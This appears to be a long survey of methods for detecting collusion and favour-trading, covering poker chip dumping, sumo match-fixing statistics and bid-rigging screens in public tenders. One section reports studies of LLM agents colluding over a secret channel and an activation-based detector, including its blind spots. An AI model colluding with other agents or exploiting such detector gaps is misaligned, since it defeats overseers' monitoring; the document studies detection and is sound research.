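The value function should therefore reflect how honest members of the population play. Using perfect play as the baseline avoids having to judge what is normal, but it treats every mistake as a gift to another player, which makes weak players look generous. An alternative is to learn the values from past games. Mazrooei worked out a way to do this, designed to reduce the noise in the table, but left testing it to future work.

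A baseline fitted to past data can hide collusion if the data include it. If a cartel has rigged a county's milk auctions for a decade, a baseline fitted to those auctions will reflect the rigged price, and the favours will not show up as deviations from it. Comparing the cartel's bids with those of firms outside it, as Pesendorfer did in his study of milk auctions, avoids this problem if the outside firms face similar costs.

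It makes sense to repeat the calculation with at least two plausible baselines and to be wary of pairs that look suspicious under only one. In the poker test, the skilled colluders kept their rank when the value function changed, while the weak colluders dropped from second to fourth on total impact.

Even a good value function may fail to detect unskilled colluders. In a further experiment, Mazrooei gave the weak programs so little information that they could only tell good cards from bad ones. The weak colluders lost money, came 60th by winnings, and did not stand out on any score. This may not matter to an investigator who cares only about harm, but it is a gap for one who has to enforce a rule against collusion.

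### When one agent's gain need not be another's loss

Poker is convenient because a pair's joint gain must come from other players' losses. Most work and trade is not zero-sum. In the timber table, for example, the effects of firm 1's decision sum to −18.

Total value can also grow. Suppose A passes a job to a specialist, B. A gives up 2, B gains 10 and the customer gains 3. Total impact is 8 and marginal impact is 10 − 3 = 7, so an honest referral looks like collusion on both scores. Only the customer's row, which shows a gain, distinguishes the two here, so the first step has to include the people who might lose. When total value can grow, a high score for a pair is weak evidence of collusion until the investigator has checked what happened to everyone else.

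A table of the agents' gains and losses will miss the harm when the injured party is not one of the agents. An investigator can then classify the actions instead. In the framework that Rose and colleagues use, every action is either self-interested and collusive or socially beneficial and not collusive.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure collusion among LLM agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings or allocating hospital resources. They use regret, or how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The "coalition advantage" is the outsiders' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. Their baseline is a run of the same agents without the feature under study rather than the best possible result, which is often out of reach in practice.

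Researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with runs where all messages were public. When the instructions told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. With ordinary cooperative instructions, it rose in 11 of 19, which is close to what chance would produce if the channel made no difference. Models whose messages an AI judge rated as more collusive did not gain more from their actions.

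Coalition advantage is a poor test for favours, though. If A gives up 2 so that B can gain 10, A's regret rises by 2 while B's stays at zero, assuming B already made its best choice. The pair's average regret rises by 1, so the favour makes the agents look less collusive. A's individual regret is more useful because it measures how much A gave up.

The auditor in these experiments also knows in advance which agents form the coalition, and each task ends after one round of decisions. The experiments therefore don't show how to find an unknown pair or trace a much later benefit to the favour that caused it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest estimating how longer tasks would have unfolded under different choices, but this would again require a value function.

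### How much data the table needs

With a million hands per trio, the poker scores had a margin of error of about ±15. Cutting the hands tenfold, to 100,000, should widen the margin by the square root of ten, to about ±47. The skilled colluders still stood out in that shorter test, scoring 88 on total impact and 73 on marginal impact. The weak colluders ranked near the top with about 30 on both, but those scores are within that margin and could be luck.

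Each pair's score combined 12 trios, so even the shorter test, with 100,000 hands per trio, used 1.2 million hands in which both programs were at the table. Mazrooei and colleagues note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At 400,000 a year, two professionals would have to play every hand together for three years to reach that total.

Two suppliers who meet in 20 auctions will never produce a record like that. A favour worth half a contract is easier to see than a small edge in poker, but the investigator will still have to rely on large favours, or pool many pairs of suppliers and look for a pattern across the group.

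An organiser who controls the setting can also create more informative data. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) design games that reveal which agents belong to the same coalition. In the simplest game, an agent can give up 1 so that another agent gains 2, and it accepts only if it shares the other's winnings. By making many such offers at once and repeatedly halving the candidates, the organiser can sort 1,000 agents into coalitions in about 12 rounds. If the organiser can use only second-price auctions with a separate reserve price for each bidder, and no coalition has more than three members, it needs about 45 rounds.

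These results assume that colluders pool their rewards and act as a single player. A ban on payments makes pooling harder. Agents that rely on favours instead would accept the offer only if they expected to get back at least half of their partner's gain. Colluders who suspected a test could decline the offer.

### Mutual information between actions

All of this depends on putting a value on positions, and in many settings nobody can. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, avoid the problem by looking only at how closely two agents' actions go together. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's:

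I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the first agent chooses x and the second chooses y, and the sum covers all combinations. The result is in bits.

Suppose two Rock Paper Scissors players each use all three moves equally often. If they choose independently, an observer who sees one player's move learns nothing about the other's, and the mutual information between their moves is 0. If they always make the same move as each other, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they match in half of all rounds instead of the third expected by chance, it is only 0.085 bits.

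Bonjour and colleagues report that the method detects varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, and they extend it to poker. The method needs no value function, so an investigator can apply it to a new setting quickly. However, it does not show whether anyone benefited or who did.

Honest agents can produce a high value on this measure by reacting to the same information. For example, two dairies raise their bids when the price of raw milk goes up, and two poker players fold when a third makes a large bet. Comparing only actions taken in similar circumstances, such as bids in auctions held while milk cost about the same, corrects for this but quickly reduces the data available for each comparison.

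The method can also miss the simplest kind of collusion. If firm 1 never bids in the north and firm 2 never bids in the south, each may be doing the other a large favour. The mutual information is still 0, because an action that never changes carries no information about anything else. The collusion table would show these favours, given a reasonable estimate of what each firm could have earned in the other's territory.

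Small samples can make independent players look coordinated. Over 30 rounds of Rock Paper Scissors, two players who choose independently will show about 0.1 bits of mutual information on average, just by chance. That is more than the 0.085 bits that players who match half the time would show in the long run. The investigator can estimate this effect by shuffling one player's moves many times and recalculating, since shuffling destroys any real coordination.

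### Newer detectors

The collusion table and mutual information both predate LLM agents, and much of the newer work builds on different evidence instead of retesting them. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) cites the mutual-information method, among other research, to justify assuming that an auctioneer can identify colluders, and then designs auction rules on that assumption. It does not test the method, so the citation is not further evidence that the method works.

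When the agents are AI systems, investigators may be able to look inside them. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) reports that colluding LLM agents share concepts in their internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that are absent from the other agents in the group. The detector looks for such pairs and needs no labelled examples of collusion. This resembles marginal impact because it removes whatever all the agents have in common.

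The experiments use NARCBench, a benchmark that runs each scenario in two versions. In one, some of the agents collude, and in the other, every agent is instructed to pursue the intended task. The detector is meant to distinguish the two versions without access to the agents' private instructions. It identifies coordination but does not measure how much value moved.

The method also requires every agent to be a copy of the same model, so that their activations are comparable. It assumes that the honest agents all have the same role. Two honest agents that share a specialised job could also share concepts that the rest of the group lacks, and the detector might then flag them. The method does not work when the agents are people or firms, or run on models whose activations the investigator cannot read.

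## Testing for deliberate losses

Many online poker sites forbid players from giving each other chips, so players who want to hand chips over lose them on purpose, which is called chip dumping. It is one of the easier deliberate losses to prove because the site records every bet and card. Sumo wrestlers have also thrown bouts for each other, but a thrown bout looks much like an honest one, so an investigator has to compare the results of many bouts.

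### Chip dumping in poker

In Replay Poker's *Poker Stories*, the free-to-play site's operations manager explains why people dump chips. Some want to help a friend through a losing streak, while others are settling a debt or paying out a share of a recent win. On real-money sites, fraudsters fund one account with stolen credit cards, dump its chips into another account, and withdraw the money. In *The 2026 money laundering and terrorist financing risks* (2026), the UK Gambling Commission rates poker between customers as a higher risk because they can use it to exchange criminal funds.

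One transfer can also lead to other favours. The operations manager notes that a player who paid for a friend's place in a tournament may hesitate to knock the friend out, since that could mean paying again.

*Gambling Typologies*, a guide from the Isle of Man's gambling regulator, the GSC, describes the basic method as making large bets on very bad hands. Suppose A and B each bet 1,000 chips, and A's hand has a one in eight chance of winning. A gets back 250 chips on average, so B gains 750. A will sometimes win by accident and can prevent that by betting almost everything and then folding, but few honest players would do this.

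The Isle of Man Financial Intelligence Unit's *Online Gambling* (2025) gives a fictional example based on the kinds of reports the unit receives. Two players in Europe regularly join the same poker games as a man in North Africa, make irrational decisions and always end up losing money to him. The sums are small, so a check for large transfers would miss them, but the site's staff notice the pattern of play.

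A site can look for several traces:

- the same accounts keep meeting at the same tables
- chips flow mostly in one direction between them
- the loser's bets do not fit the loser's cards
- the loser plays much better against everyone else
- the accounts share a home or internet address.

The Gambling Commission's *RTS 11 limiting collusion and cheating* suggests that operators record most of the data needed for these checks: who played at which table, what each account won from and lost to others, and every individual bet.

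Friends like to play together, and weak players lose to strong ones, so the first two traces prove little. Comparing how the loser plays against this opponent with how they play against others is more informative. This comparison is essential at heads-up tables, which seat only two players, because measuring marginal impact requires a third. Replay Poker notes that people dump chips at these tables because nobody else is directly affected or can see it.

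### Finding bouts that matter more to one side

Officials cannot measure how hard a sumo wrestler pushed. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, looked instead for bouts where the two wrestlers had very different amounts at stake. Their test has four steps:

1. Find a point where a win is worth far more to one side than to the other.
2. Predict the result from the two sides' ability.
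3. Measure how much more often than predicted the side that needs the win gets it.
4. Check what happens the next time the same two meet.

Sumo suits this test because a wrestler's eighth win in a tournament raises his rank much more than most other wins. In the top two divisions, each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Those with at least eight wins move up the rankings, and the rest move down. Most extra wins raise a wrestler's rank by about three places, but the eighth raises it by about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimate that a place is worth roughly $3,000 a year on average, which makes the eighth win worth about $33,000 and an ordinary win about $9,000.

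Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets an opponent with eight wins and six losses on the last day, and each would win an honest bout half the time. Throwing the bout costs the opponent half the value of an ordinary win, or $4,500, and gains the first wrestler half the value of an eighth win, or $16,500. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off, if nobody catches them.

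*Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (Hori and Iwamoto, 2013) develops this into a fuller model. The risk of injury in a real fight makes a deal more attractive, while the risk of exposure and the cost of raising cash make it less attractive. Wrestlers tend to trade wins instead of buying them when cash is hard to raise and they are likely to meet again soon. The model therefore predicts that wrestlers in the middle ranks will trade wins, while stars, who have plenty of cash and usually expect to win anyway, will buy them.

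### Measuring the excess wins

Duggan and Levitt studied more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000, involving 281 wrestlers. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight.

To allow for ability, they estimated an equation of this form:

Win = β × Bubble + γ × (difference in rank) + pair effect + error

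Win is 1 if the wrestler wins and 0 otherwise. Bubble is 1 if only this wrestler is "on the bubble", meaning the eighth win is still in doubt and within reach. It is −1 if only the opponent is on the bubble, and 0 otherwise. β is how much more often a wrestler wins when on the bubble. The pair effect captures how the two wrestlers usually do against each other, so the estimate of β compares bouts between the same two people.

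| Day of the tournament | Excess wins, in percentage points | Share of these bouts thrown, if rigging explains the whole excess |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (last) | 25 | 50% |
| 14 | 15 | 28% |
| 13 | 11 | 22% |
| 12 | 5 | 10% |
| 11 | No significant excess | – |

The last column is about twice the middle one because a thrown bout turns an even chance of winning into a certain win, which adds only half a win on average.

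The excess barely changed when Duggan and Levitt left out the pair effects or the ranks, so differences in ability do not explain it. Differences in effort might explain it, because a wrestler who stands to gain 11 places may fight harder than an opponent who stands to lose three.

### What the next meeting adds

If a wrestler deliberately lost a bout as a favour, the winner may have to return the favour in a later bout. Of the wrestlers who met when one was on the margin of a winning record, 74 percent met again within a year.

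The table shows how wrestlers who had been on the bubble in the last three days of a tournament did in their other bouts against the same opponent. The figures are percentage points above or below a 50 percent win rate.

| | Wrestlers who won the bubble bout | Wrestlers who lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Next meeting | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | +3.1 | −6.1 |

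Wrestlers who won the bubble bout did about 10 points worse at the next meeting than in the meetings before it, and then recovered. Those who lost showed no such dip. They did slightly worse than average both before and after, as expected of wrestlers a little weaker than their opponents.

Extra effort cannot easily explain this pattern. A wrestler who fought unusually hard for an eighth win should perform normally when the two next meet, not do worse for one bout and then recover. Repaying a favour would explain a single loss, but only if the opponent gave up the earlier bout on purpose.

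The dip doesn't seem to come from beaten opponents fighting harder the next time to get even. If it did, opponents should also bounce back after other defeats, and Duggan and Levitt found no such tendency. There was also no dip when both wrestlers had been on the bubble and so had both needed the win.

The reversal is too small to be all that the opponent received for losing. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers give back about two-thirds of the excess wins at the next meeting. Across all bubble bouts, including those the wrestler on the bubble lost, the excess averaged 15 points and the later drop about 7, so the share may be closer to half. Even a full return would only make up for the $4,500 the opponent gave up, unless the return win came when the opponent badly needed one. Duggan and Levitt suspect that wrestlers also paid in cash, as was often rumoured, but they had no evidence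 of it.

An investigator needs far more data to find the reversal than to find the excess. If results are otherwise like coin tosses, reliably detecting a 25-point excess takes about 30 bouts, while detecting a 10-point drop takes about 200 return meetings. A typical pair in this study met about ten times in 11 years. The test can therefore reveal trading in a sport or a large group, but it cannot prove that two particular wrestlers traded wins.

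### Scrutiny, stables and the insiders' lists

Allegations of match fixing drew heavy press coverage around three of the tournaments, in May 1996, November 1999 and January 2000. In the last three days of other tournaments, wrestlers on the bubble won 12 to 16 percentage points more often than expected, but in these three the excess disappeared. The eighth win mattered just as much, so wrestlers who were merely trying harder should still have won more often than expected. With only three tournaments the estimate is rough, and the change was statistically significant in two of the three versions of the analysis.

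The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's prizes. This is weaker evidence, because such an opponent has reason to fight harder as well as to refuse a deal.

Wrestlers live and train in groups called stables, and members of the same stable never fight each other in these tournaments. Duggan and Levitt checked whether pairs of stables traded favours. When wrestlers on the bubble did 10 percentage points better in other bouts between two stables, the wrestler on the bubble in a given bout between them was about 3 percentage points more likely to win. The other bouts included those where either stable had the wrestler on the bubble, so the pattern is hard to explain by one stable being stronger or more determined. If stable A's wrestlers were good at winning when it mattered, they should also have been good at beating stable B's wrestlers who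 were on the bubble.

If stables keep track of the favours their wrestlers owe, a wrestler can repay a favour by losing to the helper's stablemate. An investigator who follows only the original two wrestlers will miss that repayment, so it makes sense to repeat the test with teams, companies or owners in place of individuals.

The evidence on how trust develops was mixed. Wrestlers with five years at the top were about 4 percentage points more likely to win on the bubble than newcomers, which fits the idea that a wrestler needs time to build a reputation for returning favours. The number of recent meetings between two wrestlers made no clear difference, although in theory favours should be more common between wrestlers who meet often. Favours should also be rarer near the end of a career, and wrestlers in their last year did slightly worse on the bubble, but the difference could be chance.

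Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two wrestlers from the corrupt list met, the one on the bubble won 26 percentage points more often than when neither was. Bouts involving anyone on the clean list showed no significant excess. The accusers had their own reasons to speak, so their lists alone would be weak evidence, but the lists seem unlikely to match the results so well by accident. In bouts between wrestlers on neither list, the excess was 18 points, which suggests that the practice was widespread.

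### After 2000

Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010), in *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, extended the study with results up to 2006. They found that match fixing declined after January 2000 and returned between 2003 and 2006. The jump in the value of the eighth win disappeared and came back at the same times, which they see as evidence that the jump causes the fixing.

Hori and Iwamoto doubt that the eighth win ever stopped mattering much to wrestlers. The scandal around 2000 could also have made wrestlers more careful for a few years. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the results alone cannot separate their effects.

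Hori and Iwamoto collected a larger set of about 390,000 bouts from all divisions, through July 2012. The next table covers bouts between wrestlers in the middle ranks. It gives, in percentage points, the excess on the last three days and the change in the same wrestler's results against the same opponent in the following tournament. The ranges are 95 percent margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

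| | Bouts | Excess wins on the bubble | Next tournament, after winning on the bubble | Next tournament, after losing on the bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 24,467 | 18.3 ± 2.2 | −14.5 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 5.9 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 24,965 | 7.7 ± 2.4 | −3.0 ± 5.1 | −3.2 ± 5.5 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 3,042 | 3.2 ± 6.7 | −3.1 ± 18 | +0.1 ± 17 |

The first row confirms Duggan and Levitt's findings, with an even clearer difference between wrestlers who won on the bubble and those who lost. In the second period, the excess was less than half as large but still clear. There was no clear reversal in that period, since wrestlers did about 3 points worse in the next tournament whether they had won or lost on the bubble, and either figure could be due to chance.

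Hori and Iwamoto also studied trainees in the lower divisions, who fight seven bouts and need four wins to move up. The fourth win brings a similar jump in rank, so trainees have a similar reason to try harder for it. Yet those whose fourth win was still at stake did not win significantly more often than expected, and the trainees' final scores almost perfectly matched what coin tosses would produce.

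Trainees have little money to buy a win, and they cannot promise to return one because they are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament. In their last bout, they usually face someone with the same record, who needs the win just as much. The comparison with trainees is good evidence that extra effort alone does not produce the excess in the top divisions. The estimates for trainees have margins of error of about 6 to 8 points, so they rule out an excess as large as that of the top divisions in the 1990s, but not a small one.

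### The 2011 text messages

The proof came from an unrelated Japanese police investigation into illegal gambling, which more than 60 wrestlers had admitted. The World (2016) reports that officers found text messages about match fixing on phones they had seized. In February 2011, two wrestlers and a retired wrestler admitted fixing bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its next tournament, its first cancellation since 1946 according to the Taipei Times (2011).

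The association punished 23 people, telling 19 wrestlers and the head of one stable to retire and suspending three others for two years. Gould (2011), in *Yaocho update*, reported that the association lacked concrete proof in several cases. The association insisted that match fixing was an entirely new problem, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the 1990s.

Hori and Iwamoto checked whether the punished wrestlers' earlier results had been unusual. Between March 2000 and January 2011, wrestlers on the bubble won 20.5 percentage points more often than expected in bouts where the association later punished both wrestlers. The excess was 12.2 points when it punished one of them and 4.5 points when it punished neither. On average, then, the bout results implicated the same wrestlers as the evidence from the phones. The 4.5-point excess was statistically significant, so some unpunished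 wrestlers had probably thrown bouts too.

The messages also revealed a weakness in the test, because they proved that wrestlers were fixing bouts during a period when the next meeting showed no clear sign of repayment. Wrestlers may have paid in cash or repaid a stablemate. Hori and Iwamoto would also have missed later repayments because they looked only one tournament ahead. A reversal at the next meeting is strong evidence of traded wins, but its absence does not show that the earlier bout was honest.

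Hori and Iwamoto conclude that match fixing fell after the scandal to a level that statistics could not detect. The fall may be real, since wrestlers had just seen colleagues lose their careers. However, the data cover only eight tournaments, and the margin of error is wide enough to include the 7.7-point excess from before the scandal. Hori and Iwamoto acknowledge that wrestlers may also have found methods that are harder to spot, and expect that fixing could return as memories fade, because the eighth win is still worth more than the others.

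### Draws and mutual restraint

Competitors can also help each other by holding back at the same time. In poker tournaments, when one player has bet everything (gone "all-in"), the others often stop betting against each other so that more of them stay in the hand with a chance to knock that player out. Replay Poker calls this implicit collusion and notes that players do it without arranging it in advance. A player with a good hand gives up some profit by letting the others see more cards for free, but everyone left in the tournament benefits if the all-in player is eliminated.

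Chess players can do something similar with draws. A win is worth one point and a draw gives each player half a point, so two equally strong players who agree to a quick draw lose nothing on average and save their energy for other opponents. If several players from one country do this in a long tournament, one of them is more likely to win it.

Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets Collude?*, tested whether Soviet chess players drew with each other to hold off foreign rivals in international tournaments between 1940 and 1978. They modelled wins, losses and draws, and also used results from Soviet national championships, which had no foreign rivals. The pattern of draws was consistent with collusion, but not with each Soviet player competing only for himself.

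Both players benefit from a draw immediately, so neither owes the other anything afterwards and the next-meeting test would not help. The investigator has to compare the rate of draws between members of the group with the rate between equally matched players elsewhere. Some pairs draw often because both play cautiously, so it helps to have the same players' results from events where the group has nothing to gain.

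### Why betting monitors can miss favours

Investigators usually look for match fixing by watching the betting. In the Isle of Man Financial Intelligence Unit's fictional example, a woman arranges with her cousin, a professional ice hockey player, to fix a game. She opens five betting accounts with forged documents and places small bets for months. On the day of the game, she uses the same internet address to place large bets from all five accounts within minutes of each other. Staff at the betting site notice the large bets and then find that the accounts are linked.

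That example depends on somebody betting on the fixed game. A sumo wrestler who throws a bout in return for a later win profits through rank and salary, so neither wrestler needs to bet. A monitor that watches only bets would find nothing unless one of them or a friend also bet on the bout.

Even the betting odds may not move before a fixed bout. If bettors already know that wrestlers with seven wins and seven losses tend to win on the last day, bookmakers will have shortened the odds on those wrestlers before anyone agrees to a deal. To anyone monitoring the odds for sudden changes, the fixed bout would then look like an ordinary win for the favourite.

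Organisers can run the sumo test without betting data, because it needs only results, rankings and dates. Hori and Iwamoto took their data from a public website. But it works only if there is a point where a win is suddenly worth more. In a league where every win earns the same prize, investigators can't use the stakes to decide which matches to examine first, and traded losses could be spread over the whole season.

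## Testing for rotation, cover bids and abstention in auctions

Auction records usually contain more information than match results. They often show who else bid and how much, as well as who won, so an investigator can look for deliberate losses even when no contract matters far more than the rest. Most of the evidence comes from public tenders, in which firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins.

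The OECD distinguishes four ways of rigging a tender, which a cartel can combine. The table lists the traces each can leave, taken mostly from the OECD's list of warning signs.

| Strategy | What the firms do | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bidding | Some members bid too high to win, or add terms the buyer cannot accept | Firms that always bid and never win, or a wide gap between the winning bid and the rest |
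| Bid suppression | Some members stay out or withdraw their bids | Few bids, with regular suppliers missing |
| Bid rotation | Members take turns to win | Wins that alternate, or that add up to steady shares |
| Market allocation | Members divide up customers, regions or types of contract | Firms that win only in certain areas, or local suppliers that charge more for nearby deliveries than for distant ones |

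Members of a rotation may aim for equal contract values, or for shares that match each firm's size, rather than take turns in a strict order. An investigator should therefore add up the contract values as well as count the wins.

All these traces can have innocent causes. The OECD notes that a firm may decline to bid because it is too busy, and that a high bid may reflect a different cost estimate. The tests below therefore screen for collusion but do not prove it.

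### The spread and spacing of bids

Honest bidders base their bids on their own costs, which differ, so their bids spread out. A firm that has agreed to lose only has to bid more than the chosen winner. The losing bids in a rigged tender are therefore often close together, with a gap between them and the winning bid.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, list several measures of this pattern. Two of them are

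coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids / average bid

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids.

Here are two invented tenders with the same winning bid:

| Bids, in thousands | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 0.080 | 0.5 |
| 100, 105, 106, 107, 108 | 0.030 | 3.9 |

The second tender looks more suspicious on both measures. The next table gives the median values in four markets with known cartels, three in Swiss construction and one in Brazilian oil infrastructure.

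| | Variation, cartel | Variation, competitive | Distance, cartel | Distance, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss market A | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Swiss market B | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Swiss market C | 0.060 | 0.099 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Brazil | 0.061 | 0.161 | 1.38 | 0.61 |

Bids varied less under the cartel in all four markets, but the relative distance barely changed in two of them. Cartel and competitive tenders also overlap a lot in how much their bids vary. In Swiss market A, more than a quarter of the cartel's tenders had more variation than the median competitive tender.

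No single threshold works in every market. The median cartel tender in Brazil, at 0.061, had almost as much variation as the median competitive tender in Swiss market A. An investigator should compare many tenders with others from the same market, taken from a time or region in which firms probably competed.

The Swiss cartels show how such clusters can arise. The firms met as often as once a week to allocate contracts. Sometimes they brought draft bids to the meeting and used the average to set the winning and losing bids.

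### Missing bids just above the winning bid

When firms bid independently, some of them lose by a very small amount. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that such near misses were unusually rare in Japanese public works auctions. They calculated a margin for every bidder:

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

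The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. If it is 100 and the two lowest bids are 94 and 95, the winner's margin is −1 percent and the runner-up's is +1 percent. An investigator runs the test by plotting all bidders' margins and looking for a dip around zero.

Chassang and colleagues found the dip in data on about 7,100 municipal auctions from 2004 to 2018 and about 78,000 national ones from 2001 to 2006. One likely reason is that firms that have agreed to lose avoid bidding close to the winner, so that they do not win by mistake.

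The dip is suspicious because an honest winner would be giving up money. Suppose a firm has won 100 auctions, and in none of them did the next bid come within 1 percent of its own. The firm could have raised every bid by 1 percent, kept all 100 contracts and earned more. A competitive firm should therefore expect a 1 percent increase to cost it about one win in a hundred, or more. In general,

D(ρ) ≤ D(0) / (1 + ρ)

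where D(0) is the share of auctions the firm wins and D(ρ) is the share it would win if it raised all its bids by a fraction ρ. This holds whatever the firms know about each other's costs. However, it assumes that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs, so it does not cover firms that are short of capacity.

This condition alone detected very little when Chassang and colleagues applied it to all the auctions together, probably because honest bids filled the gaps that rigged ones left. It works better alongside a second check for whether firms could have gained by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, bidders won 22.6 percent of the time and would have won 66.2 percent of the time had they bid 2 percent lower. That cut would have paid off for a typical firm whose profit was more than about 3 percent of its bid.

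High costs could explain why a firm did not cut its bid, but they would also give it more reason to raise the bid if doing so would lose it few contracts. In Tsuchiura, a rise of 0.08 percent would have lost almost none. Chassang and colleagues combined the two checks and estimated that at most 40 percent of the city's bids were competitive, assuming that every firm charged at least 2.5 percent more than its costs.

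The best evidence that the dip reflects collusion comes from four rings that Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated. Among firms that made traffic signs, bridges and floodgates, the dip disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

### Bidders who barely won and barely lost

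A ring whose members bid close to the chosen winner leaves no large gap between the winning bid and the others. An investigator can look for rotation in the list of winners, but contracts can also rotate among honest firms. A firm that has just won a large contract may be short of workers and bid less keenly for the next one. The firm that won a contract last time, called the incumbent, may win it again because it knows the job.

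*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2023) separates these explanations by comparing only firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Suppose a firm would lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it bid 1 percent more, and raise it by 5 points if it bid 1 percent less. It is then as likely to win by less than 1 percent as to lose by less than 1 percent. This holds whether the firm is busy or idle, so if bidding is competitive, narrow winners and narrow losers should have about the same amount of work on average. Under collusive rotation, narrow winners will have less work, because the ring gives the contract to a firm that has not won recently.

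The test has four steps:

1. Calculate each bidder's margin, as in the missing-bids test.
2. Measure each firm's backlog, which is the value of the contracts it won in the previous 90 days, relative to its own average. Record whether it is the incumbent.
3. Fit one line to the narrow winners and another to the narrow losers. In the Japanese data, narrow meant within about 2 percent of the reserve price.
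4. Measure the jump between the lines where the margin is zero. Less backlog among the winners points to rotation, and more incumbents among them points to a ring that lets each member keep its contracts.

An investigator who suspects that firms have divided up territory can use the distance to the site in place of backlog.

Kawai and colleagues first tried the test on school-milk auctions in Ohio from 1980 to 1990, a separate case from the Florida and Texas cartels. Three dairies near Cincinnati faced charges of collusion, and their representatives testified that the dairies had agreed not to undercut the incumbent. The table leaves out two years in which the cartel broke down.

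| | Incumbent's win rate | Extra share of incumbents among narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Only accused dairies bid | 86% | 38 points |
| No accused dairy bid | 81% | 7 points (not significant) |

Incumbents won about equally often in both groups, so their overall win rate would have shown very little. The difference appeared only in close auctions. The estimate has a margin of error of about 35 points because it rests on only 266 bids.

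The second dataset covers about 11,200 construction auctions in 16 Japanese municipalities. Kawai and colleagues chose municipalities without a visible dip in the margins, where the missing-bids test does not apply. Nobody has been charged with collusion in these auctions, but narrow losers had significantly more backlog than narrow winners, by 0.14 standard deviations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations among high bids and close to zero among low ones, as expected if collusion raises prices.

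Narrow winners were also 18 points more likely to be incumbents. This gap was at least as large among low bids, so it did not follow the same pattern. However, the estimate for low bids uses fewer than 500 bids.

### Groups that enter and bid together

Some tenders award the contract to the firm whose bid is closest to the average. A group of firms can win these by entering together and moving the average. Suppose seven outsiders' bids average 100. If two members of a group bid 120 and a third bids 104.4, the average of all ten bids is 104.4, and the third member wins.

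Chassang and colleagues note that Conley and Decarolis (2016) built a test around this incentive, which looks for coordination in both firms' entry decisions and their bids. An investigator can apply the idea by comparing a suspected group with many random groups of similar firms. If the suspects enter the same tenders more often than 99 percent of the random groups do, they probably do not decide independently. The same comparison can show whether their bids move the average unusually far. The investigator first needs a list of suspects, which might come from shared addresses, owners or past joint bids.

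In auctions where the lowest bid wins, colluders may instead coordinate by not bidding. Suppose a firm bids on 60 percent of the road jobs within 30 kilometres of its depot, but on none of the 20 such jobs that one particular rival enters. If the firm decided independently each time, the probability of this would be 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The investigator would still have to exclude jobs that the firm could not do and months when it was too busy.

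### Finding recurrent losers from names alone

Many public buyers publish the names of the bidders but not the losing bids. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) presents a test that needs only the bidders' names and which of them won. For any two firms A and B, it checks whether B wins surprisingly often when A also bids.

1. Take the tenders of one buying office over about three years, and keep the pairs of firms that met at least three times.
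2. Assume that every bidder in a tender has an equal chance of winning, such as 1/3 when there are three bidders.
3. Calculate the probability, p, that B would win at least as many of the shared tenders as it did.
4. Correct for the number of tests, since a few small probabilities will turn up by chance among hundreds of pairs. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction used here aims to keep false discoveries to about 5 percent of the pairs it flags.
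5. Flag the pair if it passes the correction and B won at least three times.

Suppose A and B met only in three-bidder tenders and B won all of them. If no other pair in the office has a small p-value, the p-value for B's wins must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests to be significant.

| B's wins against A | p | Passes with 200 tests (limit 0.00025) | Passes with 400 tests (limit 0.000125) |
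|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.0014 | No | No |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0005 | No | No |
| 8 of 8 | 0.00015 | Yes | No |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005 | Yes | Yes |

Each pair of firms counts as two tests, one for each direction, so 200 tests cover 100 pairs. The limit is looser when an office has several suspicious pairs. With 200 tests, if six pairs each had six wins out of six, all six would pass, because the limit for the sixth-smallest p is 6 × 0.00025 = 0.0015.

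Villamil and Kertész applied the test to 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025. They treated each office in each three-year period as a separate market, ran 245,368 tests and flagged 8,728 relationships, or 3.6 percent. In 84 percent of these, the recurrent loser won none of the tenders that both firms entered. In the most extreme example they describe, two firms entered the same 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

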